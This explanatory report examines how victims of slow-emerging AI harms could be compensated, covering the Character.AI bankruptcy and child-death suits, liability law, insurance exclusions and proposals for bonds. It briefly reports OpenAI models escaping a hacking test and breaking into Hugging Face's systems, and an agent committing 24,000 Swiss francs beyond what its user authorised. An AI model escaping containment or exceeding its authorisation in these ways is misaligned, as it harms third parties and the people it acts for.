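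Character.AI spent more on running its chatbots than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

### The suits over children's deaths

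Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, 2024). Shareholders took their money out through the Google deal after Setzer's death but before anyone had sued over it. There is no evidence that they did so to avoid liability, but the effect on later claimants is the same as if they had.

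In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including claims against Google. She declined at that stage to hold that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. She also allowed product defect claims that concerned the app's design.

Families of other minors filed three more suits in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Later that year the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a complaint that the characters were designed to entice children and put engagement ahead of their wellbeing.

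In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle, for undisclosed amounts, suits over injuries to underage users, including two teenagers' suicides (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, 2025). No jury had yet decided whether a chatbot had caused a death. Judge Conway's ruling did not decide that question either, because a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true when deciding whether a case may proceed.

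The causal link is hard to prove in either direction, because a teenager who is already depressed may spend more time with a chatbot. But the evidence in these cases is unusually detailed, since the logs preserve what the chatbot wrote to the child, sometimes until shortly before the death. An illness that appears ten years later would be much harder to link to any particular conversation.

### Bankruptcy and auction

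Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Koebler reported that the company's own filings indicate the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. The case is therefore poor evidence that injury suits ruin AI companies, but it does suggest that an AI company can fail for commercial reasons within about four years of launch, long before slow harms to its users would appear.

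We can't tell from one bankruptcy how often this will happen. Google could pay claims that would ruin a start-up, while many small companies that build products on other firms' models would leave even less for claimants than Character.AI.

The company proposed to sell its assets in two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, along with certain legal claims the company owned. In November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC agreed to pay $10 million for most of the rest, including the app, the AI models and users' chats.

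Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to protect young users' data, according to *States Seek Children’s Data Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Knauth, 2026). In November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned sale of users' chats. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the buyer would have had no duty to protect the chats, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reported.

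Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI said the buyer would keep the service running and would not receive under-18s' accounts or data. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

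### Who stands to be paid

The two sales would bring in about $44.7 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law sets the order in which claimants are paid.

| Order of payment | Who they are | Position at Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | Secured lenders, up to the value of the assets pledged to them | The company's announcement of the auction result names none |
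| Second | Lawyers, bankers and suppliers during the bankruptcy, then some unpaid wages and taxes | Three months of losses at the August rate would come to about $25 million |
| Third | Ordinary creditors, including people with injury claims | The company listed more than 200 parties as possible creditors |
| Last | Shareholders | They receive nothing unless everyone above them is paid in full |

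Injury claimants and ordinary creditors share whatever reaches the third group in proportion to their claims. Suppose that secured lenders and the costs of the case take $25 million, which leaves about $20 million. With $50 million of ordinary debts and no injury claims, each creditor gets 40 cents on the dollar. Injury claims of $50 million would reduce that to 20 cents, and claims of $200 million would reduce it to 8 cents.

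The families who settled in January may already have their money, some of it from Google. If Character Technologies still owed them anything in October, they probably rank as ordinary creditors for the unpaid part.

Liability insurance could change these figures, because an insurer's money would go to people with covered claims and not to lenders or suppliers. The company may well have a policy, but neither the auction announcement nor Bot Mutiny's account of the first court filings mentions an insurer, so claimants cannot count on one. According to that account, the company had not yet filed its lists of assets and debts in mid-October, and the documents did not address how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

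### Selling a business free of old claims

A company that buys another's assets does not ordinarily take on its liabilities, but courts may hold the buyer liable in some cases, such as when it is really the old company under a new owner. A few states, including California and New Jersey, go further and can hold a buyer liable for the seller's defective products if it continues making the same product line.

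A bankruptcy sale can remove even the risk that a buyer inherits the seller's liabilities. Section 363 of the bankruptcy code lets a court approve a sale "free and clear" of others' interests in the assets. In a 2003 case about the airline TWA, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that these interests could include claims that the buyer would otherwise inherit. Buyers pay more for assets without old liabilities, which helps existing creditors, but people who don't yet know they are injured may be left with no solvent company to sue.

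Character Technologies asked for such an order, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) gave everyone until 18 November to object. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction required the court to find that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closed. The final terms may differ.

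An earlier draft of the bidding rules would have treated creditors who did not object as having consented to the sale. The company dropped that clause, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026). The clause would have been especially harsh on future claimants, who do not yet have a reason to object.

Two New York cases suggest that a sale order may not bind people who are injured after the sale. Grumman Olson, which made truck bodies, went bankrupt in 2002 and sold much of its business free of claims the next year. In 2008 Denise Frederico was hurt when a truck that Grumman had built in 1994 hit a pole. She sued the buyer, which argued that the sale order protected it. A bankruptcy judge and then, in 2012, a federal district judge disagreed. They reasoned that Frederico could not have known in 2003 that she would be injured, so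 she'd had no chance to defend her rights. The ruling allowed her to sue, but she still had to show that state law made the buyer responsible.

General Motors went bankrupt in June 2009 and sold its main business to a new company within weeks. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The new company did not begin recalling them until 2014. When owners and crash victims sued, it argued that the court order approving the sale blocked their claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the order could not block claims by people whom the old company should have warned. The old company knew or should have known about the defect and had the owners' addresses, but it had not written to warn them.

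GM's victims were also lucky that the new company, which bought the business, had agreed to cover accidents after the sale, even in cars the old company had built. It later paid about $595 million through a voluntary fund for ignition switch deaths and injuries. The contract terms that Rijo describes include no comparable promise from Smirks and Pangs, and we can't tell from the company's name how much money it has.

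### Harmed at 13, suing at 25

A girl who used Character.AI in 2024, when she was 13, might not connect a long-standing psychological illness with the chatbot until 2036. Frederico was injured after the Grumman sale, but this girl was exposed before the bankruptcy, which could weaken her legal position. Under a 2010 appeals court decision about the retailer Grossman's, which applies in Delaware, a claim arises when a person is exposed to the product, even if the illness appears much later. So she may already have a claim against Character Technologies without knowing it.

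A bankruptcy court sets a deadline for filing claims, and people who miss it usually lose their share. The deadline binds her only if she received adequate notice. Companies must normally write to creditors they can identify, but a newspaper advertisement may be enough for the rest. Character.AI should be able to email most of its account holders, so her lawyers could argue, as in the GM case, that an advertisement was not enough.

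A direct email might leave her worse off, because if she ignored it, a court might later hold that she'd had her chance to file. She would get it at 15, when she may feel well, and she would need an adult to file for her. One minor filed a statement in the case through a guardian, as Rijo reported, but that child already had a reason to take part. Asbestos bankruptcies can deal with this problem by giving future claimants a representative and a trust. Judges have sometimes appointed such representatives in other bankruptcies, including that of the airbag maker Takata in Delaware, but she isn't guaranteed one.

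Even if she missed no deadline, she would struggle to find someone who could pay. Bankruptcy does not normally wipe out the debts of a company that sells all its assets and closes, but by 2036 Character Technologies will probably have distributed whatever it had. She could try to sue the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, in a state that holds the buyer of a product line responsible for injuries caused by the seller's earlier products. She would have to overcome the sale order and persuade a court that a chatbot counts as a product, and the buyer would have to still be in business.

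Google is the defendant most likely to have money. The Supreme Court ruled in the 2024 Purdue Pharma case that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot release third parties from claims without the claimants' consent, so Character.AI's plan shouldn't protect Google from her claim. But she would have to prove that Google shared responsibility for a product another company ran. She may also be too late. Many states start the limitation period only when a child turns 18 and then allow two or three years, so her time to sue would end in 2031 or 2032. Some would give her longer if she could not reasonably have discovered the cause of her illness sooner.

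Keeping under-18s' data from the buyer protects their privacy, but if the bankrupt company then deletes the chats, a child who kept no copy also loses her best evidence of what the chatbot told her. An independent custodian could keep the chats sealed and release them only to the user or a court.

On the present facts she would most likely recover nothing.

### What cover bought at launch could have changed

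An occurrence policy from 2024 would have helped her most because, unlike a claims-made policy, it would still cover her claim in 2036. At an assumed rate of 3% a year, $100 million of cover would have cost $3 million a year, slightly less than the company spent on computing in an average week of 2024. However, an insurer might have refused to cover the product or excluded psychological injury.

A surety bond would have helped fewer people. At $500,000 a claim, a $10 million bond pays 20 people, and the first families to sue could easily use it up. The surety might also have cancelled the bond once it noticed the company's losses.

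The sum is so hard to set because nobody knows how many people have valid claims. If one in a thousand of the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors led to a valid claim, there would be 2,100 claims. A $100 million policy would pay about $48,000 per claim. The cash from both sales would pay about $21,000 per claim, even if other creditors received nothing. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one.

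A rule that applied when money left the company might have worked better than one based on its finances at launch. In 2022 Character.AI had little revenue and no record of claims, but two years later the Google deal brought in a reported $2.7 billion. Five percent of that would have put $135 million in a trust, about three times the cash from the two sales. The coal bond bill of January 2026 would similarly require a new calculation whenever a mining permit was transferred.

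Investors would object that such a trust might lock up $135 million for an injury that no court ever links to the product. They would want any unclaimed money back by a set date. If that date were 2034, ten years after the deal, the trust would close two years before the girl connected her illness with the chatbot.

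## AI liability law and the insurance available to AI companies

The girl who used Character.AI at 13 would struggle to find anyone able to pay her in 2036. Someone harmed by a richer company's AI may no longer have a legal claim by the time they discover the injury.

### Negligence and product defects

The United States has no general AI liability statute, so victims mostly rely on state law that courts developed for older products. In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In a product liability claim, the victim must prove that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was practicable or the seller did not warn of a danger. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product.

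Foreseeability is a particular problem with AI. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will make in answer to a new question. A user also cannot predict every step taken by an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. If courts required someone to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, they would seldom find anyone liable. Some scholars would ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this test could establish a duty of care but doubts that it would show how to divide the blame.

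Delay adds to the difficulty. A court hearing a case in 2042 about a chatbot from 2027 would have to decide what a careful developer should have known in 2027 about the effects of years of companionship with a chatbot. Asbestos victims won early cases partly because their lawyers found evidence that manufacturers had known of the danger. An AI company's old safety research could provide similar evidence if it still exists.

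### Developer or deployer?

The Trump administration has made liability central to its AI safety policy. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But she found few precedents for deciding who pays when an AI agent causes damage, since both the developer and the user shape what it does.

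In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had chosen the goal, the agent had chosen the means, and the developer had built an agent that could make such a commitment. Yao would have courts read the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The further it departed from any plan the user endorsed, the stronger the case for holding the developer responsible.

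Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law does not specify how these companies should divide the damages.

For a late victim, it may matter more whether a court can make either company pay the whole sum. If a developer and a deployer each have a 46% chance of surviving fifteen years, as at the 5% failure rate assumed earlier, the chance that at least one survives is

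1 − (0.54 × 0.54) = 71%

This assumes their failures are independent, which is optimistic for two companies in the same industry. A model state product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable in this way.

### Proving what a retired model did

A victim who sues in 2042 over a model she used in 2027 must show which version she used, what output it produced for her, why that version was defective and how it injured her. Testing the 2042 version would prove little. Even a saved copy of the old model might not reproduce the original answers, because they vary by chance and depend on the instructions, filters and stored memories that the company added. The log of her conversations would be much better evidence.

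The AI company usually holds the log of what its models did. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions, and OpenAI had not agreed to provide it, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A court can order a defendant to hand over its records, but it cannot recover records that the defendant deleted ten years earlier.

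As with cancers after a nuclear accident, statistics alone would rarely prove the cause. If using a product multiplies a person's risk of an illness by R, the share of illnesses among users that the product caused is

(R − 1) ÷ R

This share exceeds half only if the product more than doubles the risk. Suppose that heavy use of a companion chatbot in childhood raises the chance of serious depression by age thirty from 20% to 26%. R is then 1.3, and the chatbot caused about 23% of the depression among its heavy childhood users. It would have harmed six in every hundred of these users, but none could show from the statistics alone that she was probably one of them. She would need evidence about her own case, such as a chat log in which the chatbot urged her to hurt herself.

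Someone harmed by a chatbot may have used several companies' chatbots and be unable to tell which one caused the harm. American courts met a similar problem with DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters many years later. The daughters often could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Many other states rejected this approach. It would also suit chatbots less well, because DES pills were practically identical, whereas one chatbot may be much more dangerous than another.

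### Time limits in the United States

Most states allow two or three years for an injury claim, and many start that period only when the victim discovers the injury or reasonably should have, which helps people who fall ill late. Some states also set a final deadline for product claims. Indiana generally bars them ten years after the product reaches its first user, and Texas fifteen years after the first sale, though Texas makes an exception for diseases whose symptoms appear later. It isn't obvious how a court would date the first sale of a chatbot that its developer alters every few weeks.

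Victims of biased decisions often have less time to bring a claim. A job applicant who suspects discrimination generally has 180 or 300 days to complain to the federal government, depending on the state. A rejected loan applicant generally has five years from the rejection to sue under federal lending law. If a lending model unfairly rejected someone in 2027 and nobody detected the bias until 2033, the applicant would normally be too late to sue.

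Recent proposals would give late claimants more time to sue. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would allow four years from when a victim discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, and would pause that period during a disability, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on strict liability, would allow six years from discovery of the injury.

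That bill's rule on published model weights is less generous to victims. A developer that released weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use of them, but only for five years after the release. In year eight, copies would still be in circulation, but a victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

Some lawmakers have proposed narrowing liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, filed in February 2026, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A victim who could prove only carelessness would then have no claim against the developer for such harm, even if the developer was well insured.

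### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has gone further in writing rules for late injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

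A victim has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The long-stop, or final deadline, is normally ten years after the product came onto the market. It extends to 25 years if a personal injury was so slow to appear that the victim could not sue within ten. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the law, describes these as cases where symptoms emerge slowly "according to medical evidence". If the manufacturer substantially modifies a product, the period starts again for the modified version.

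The directive would treat the four slow AI harms very differently.

| Harm from a product first marketed in 2027 | What the directive covers | Last year to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaw in AI-written code | Damage to private property and personal data, but not to purely business property | 2037 |
| Psychological harm to a young user | Medically recognised damage to psychological health | 2052, if the injury was slow to appear |
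| Biased decision found late | Nothing for a lost loan or job in itself | No claim under the directive |
| Misuse of published model weights | Injury and private property damage, if a defect contributed and the release was commercial | 2037, or 2052 for a slow injury |

A child harmed by a chatbot in 2027 could therefore still sue at age thirty. The 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, barred all claims after ten years. The old directive still governs products marketed before 9 December 2026, including the AI models people have used so far. Even 25 years would have been too short for many asbestos victims, whose diseases could take up to 45 years to appear.

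The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would help victims when an AI model is opaque, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so they may not help if the company deleted its logs long before anyone complained.

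Another defence could defeat the claims that have the 25-year long-stop. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific knowledge when the product came onto the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Suppose a developer releases a companion chatbot in 2027 and retires it in 2029, and researchers first learn in 2040 that such products harm children. The developer would have a strong argument that the defect was undiscoverable. Member states may restrict this defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it, so a government worried about slow-emerging harm could restrict it for companion chatbots.

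CSIS quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform keeps the limits that made the old directive "largely ineffective". His criticism fits biased decisions and business losses well, but it seems too harsh for slow-emerging personal injuries, where the extra fifteen years and the presumptions are real improvements.

The directive does not require anyone to buy insurance or set money aside. If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may, but need not, compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. A scheme like Britain's for mesothelioma victims, which is funded by a levy, would qualify. By December 2030 the European Commission must report on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

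The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to ease the burden of proof in claims based on fault, including discrimination claims that product law leaves out. It formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025, so victims of biased decisions depend on national law and existing EU rules against discrimination. Britain is outside both directives. An Ada Lovelace Institute study cited by CSIS found that British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so most claimants there must prove negligence.

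### The bills in Congress

Several American bills would create new liability for AI developers. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when developers' agents harm them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Like the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, with which they compared it, the SAFE AI Act would also set up a regulator that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones.

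None of these bills is law, and it is unclear whether any of them would also make developers prove that they can pay. Without such a rule, the SAFE AI Act would give victims stronger claims against companies that might no longer have any money.

Federal law could also take away victims' claims. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. If the override covered state injury law, victims could lose the longer time limits for suing that some states allow.

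### What the developers could pay

The largest AI developers carry little insurance for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. The settlement shows that a rich developer can survive a very large claim without insurance. But the authors in that case sued within a few years of the copying, while the company was growing fast, so the settlement is weak evidence of whether a developer could pay a claim that arrives in 2041.

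OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive would protect victims whose harm emerges late only if it held safe assets of its own or bought reinsurance.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe to their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the twelve months before the event, and CSIS found comparable terms at other developers. Suppose a small company pays $200,000 a year for a model, builds a tutoring app with it, and then loses a $5 million injury case. It could recover at most $200,000 from the developer, or 4% of the damages. The main developers promise to cover customers against copyright claims, but not against claims over deaths, injuries or discrimination.

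An injured person who never signed the contract between the developer and the deployer can still sue the developer directly, and the EU directive forbids contracts from limiting what a victim can claim under the directive. A cap on what the developer owes the deployer mainly increases the risk that the deployer will go bankrupt. If the victim can prove a case only against the deployer, she may then recover very little.

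Developers' revenue is growing quickly, but so are their obligations. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, almost nine times the revenue. Most were for future computing rather than debt, and revenue has risen substantially since. But if growth stopped, suppliers and lenders would compete with victims for the company's assets.

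Suppose a developer failed with $40 billion in assets. It owed $25 billion to lenders with a claim on its data centres, $60 billion to other creditors and $10 billion to people its products had injured. If creditors were paid in the same order as at Character.AI, the victims would get about 21 cents on the dollar, before bankruptcy costs.

Google and Microsoft are better placed because they have other businesses, which earned large profits before the AI boom. They may well be able to pay in fifteen years, but nobody can be sure. General Motors was the world's largest carmaker for most of the twentieth century, and it went bankrupt in 2009. A government that accepts an AI company's present wealth as proof that it can pay in 2041 is accepting a self-bond.

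### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Most American companies' existing liability policies do not mention AI, but lawyers and insurers generally agree that they cover it. Insurers call this silent cover, because they did not consider the risk when they set the price. They have started to remove it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The exclusion for general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026.

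More than 60 insurers applied to state regulators in 2026 to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS. In April, The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. These approvals do not mean that 80% of policies now exclude AI. AIG, for example, won approval for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. By November, however, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most business clients had not checked their cover.

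Some AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Other insurers still cover AI claims, but only up to a small part of the policy's normal limit.

As with asbestos, the new exclusions do not cancel older occurrence policies, so a 2024 policy might still pay in 2040 for a chatbot injury that occurred in 2024. General liability policies usually cover bodily injury, but many American courts have held that this does not include purely emotional harm. A family whose child died would therefore have a better chance of collecting under such a policy than an adult with long-standing depression.

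CSIS also cites a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of business insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. It presents the table as evidence that insurers are retreating, but this is doubtful because the broker Aon made the original analysis in 2023, before insurers introduced most of their AI exclusions. Many of the gaps are also normal, since employment policies, for example, aren't meant to cover patent infringement. The table suggests that product and general liability policies were still the main source of cover for physical injuries.

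### Why insurers find AI hard to cover

Insurers often judge a new risk against nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI and marked some as violations of what traditional insurance requires. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the summary of that study, single out three problems:

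- **The largest possible loss is too big.** Faulty code or bad medical advice from one model could cause damage across many companies at once.
- **The average loss is too high and too uncertain.** Claims could range from a wrong refund to a large regulatory fine, and insurers have few past cases to learn from.
- **Insurers know much less than their customers.** They often can't check how a company uses AI or whether its safeguards work, and the companies most likely to want cover may be the riskiest.

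The Geneva Association acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. It expects claims to become frequent enough in the medium term for insurers to estimate how often they occur. That could happen with chatbots that give customers wrong information, since those mistakes come to light within days. Collecting similar data on psychological injuries that appear in adulthood would take decades, and by then the products would have changed completely. None of the nine criteria deals directly with latency, so the ratings may understate the difficulty of insuring slow harms.

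A lack of demand does not seem to be holding back insurance for AI. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for businesses in six countries, and more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, although the association warns that this figure is surprisingly high. More than 60% of medium and large firms believed their existing policies already covered generative AI risks. Some will probably learn at their next renewal or claim that they were wrong.

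### What the specialists sell

A few specialist insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's error rate rises above an agreed level. AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models, so the addition may not cover a business that just uses ChatGPT.

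Most of these products protect businesses against errors that show up quickly. A chatbot that performed exactly as its developer intended while slowly making a child more isolated would not trigger Munich Re's cover. Testudo, which entered the market in January 2026, sells claims-made cover, which requires the claim to arrive during the policy period. PICC, a Chinese state insurer, has the same requirement. Neither policy would normally help a victim who sued after the insured company had closed.

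The limits are also small for a product with millions of users. If a chatbot injured 5,000 children, a $50 million policy would pay $10,000 per child, or less if legal costs count towards the limit. The same policy might be adequate for a deployer with a few hundred customers.

### One fault, thousands of claims

An AI insurer, like a coal surety, could face many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $25 million each, and each company has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $250 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than twenty in a year is below one in 500, so $500 million would nearly always be enough.

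If all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault in that model, the expected cost is still $250 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $25 billion in the other, so it needs fifty times as much capital to be sure of paying.

The real market is somewhere between these two cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on just three developers. If those three had equal shares, a fault in one developer's models could reach about 270 of the 1,000 companies and cost the insurer nearly $7 billion. Not every company would suffer a full loss, because they use the models for different tasks and some would catch the error.

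Slow-emerging harm makes this worse, because insurers may keep selling cover for years before anyone notices the fault. With occurrence policies, a single defect could produce claims on every policy sold since the model's release, as asbestos did. With claims-made policies, most claims could arrive in the few years after discovery, when insurers would be trying to leave the market.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". He has also said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover the leading developers. An insurer with silent AI cover (policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses) may not know which of its customers use the same model, whereas a coal surety knows which mines it has guaranteed.

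### Could cover reach billions by 2030?

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they work together to share data on incidents, agree on standards and policy wording, and model the damage that a widely used system could cause. A large company would then buy its cover in layers from many insurers, so no single insurer would bear the whole loss.

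Trout and colleagues accept that data on past claims will always lag behind AI, since the length of task that an agent can complete doubles about every four months. They propose that insurers test each system before covering it and use the results to set the price, much as cyber insurers can hire people to attack a customer's network. Insurers have cooperated on safety before, as when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

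Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would profit from a larger market. His many co-authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and established insurers, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim. The specialists' current top limit of $50 million would have to slightly more than double each year for about four years to reach even $1 billion by 2030. Layering could speed this up, but cyber insurance took about twenty years to become a standard product.

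Cyber insurance is another reason to doubt that insurers will insist on safety. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements were shallow and poorly enforced. Insurers could test AI systems to learn how careful each customer is, as Shavell's argument requires, provided they don't lose business to rivals who skip the tests.

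The forecast also leaves out some of the largest losses. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude damage from failures of upstream model providers until insurers can manage the risk of thousands of claims at once. A deployer could then have a large AI policy that did not cover damage caused by a fault in the model. Trout and colleagues think governments and new institutions would have to share the cost of catastrophes.

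The plan is best suited to flawed code and faulty business agents, because testers can look for those problems before release. It is less suited to slow-emerging harms, since no test in 2030 could show how a companion chatbot will affect a twelve-year-old by the time she is thirty.

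## Proposals for AI bonds, escrow, compulsory insurance and shared liability

Lawyers, economists and insurers have suggested many ways to pay for AI harm that no single company could afford. Most of their proposals focus on sudden disasters, such as an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid, and give little attention to victims who appear fifteen years later. A single example can test how all the proposals handle delayed harm.

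In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a companion model in 2027 and fails in 2035, leaving nothing for its creditors. In 2042, researchers trace psychological injuries in 100,000 people to their use of the model as children in its first year. Their losses average $100,000, or $10 billion in total. Nobody expected these injuries when the model came out. A further, generous assumption is that courts accept the evidence, so only the money to compensate the victims is in doubt.

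### Escrow and ordinary policies

The simplest arrangement is an escrow account. If the trustee earns 3% a year, having $10 billion in 2042 would take

$10 billion ÷ 1.03¹⁵ = $6.4 billion

in 2027. No regulator could justify demanding that for a harm nobody had noticed. A more realistic $500 million would grow to about $779 million, or $7,800 per victim. Even that depends on the escrow agreement. If the trustee had to return unclaimed money after ten years, the account would have been empty since 2037.

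A claims-made policy from 2027 would pay nothing, because it would have lapsed long before anyone claimed, but an occurrence policy from that year would still cover these victims up to its limit. Each victim would receive $20,000 from a $2 billion policy, or $500 from a $50 million policy, the most that specialist insurers now offer.

Occurrence policies suit injuries that begin early and show late, but they don't cover damage that first happens after the policy has ended, even if the danger arose while it was in force. If the model had written code with a security flaw in 2027 and criminals first exploited it in 2042, the damage would date from 2042, when the developer had no policy. The same problem arises when someone misuses an old open model.

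### Catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened before the bond's term ended, the money would help pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get it back.

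The coupon has two parts:

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, because investors charge more for risks they understand poorly. That gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same prices, $10 billion of cover would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, or $15 billion to $21 billion over fifteen years, which is more than the harm itself.

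Catastrophe bonds usually last three to five years. Investors who bought one in 2027 would be repaid by 2032, and a developer that failed in 2035 could not pay for another.

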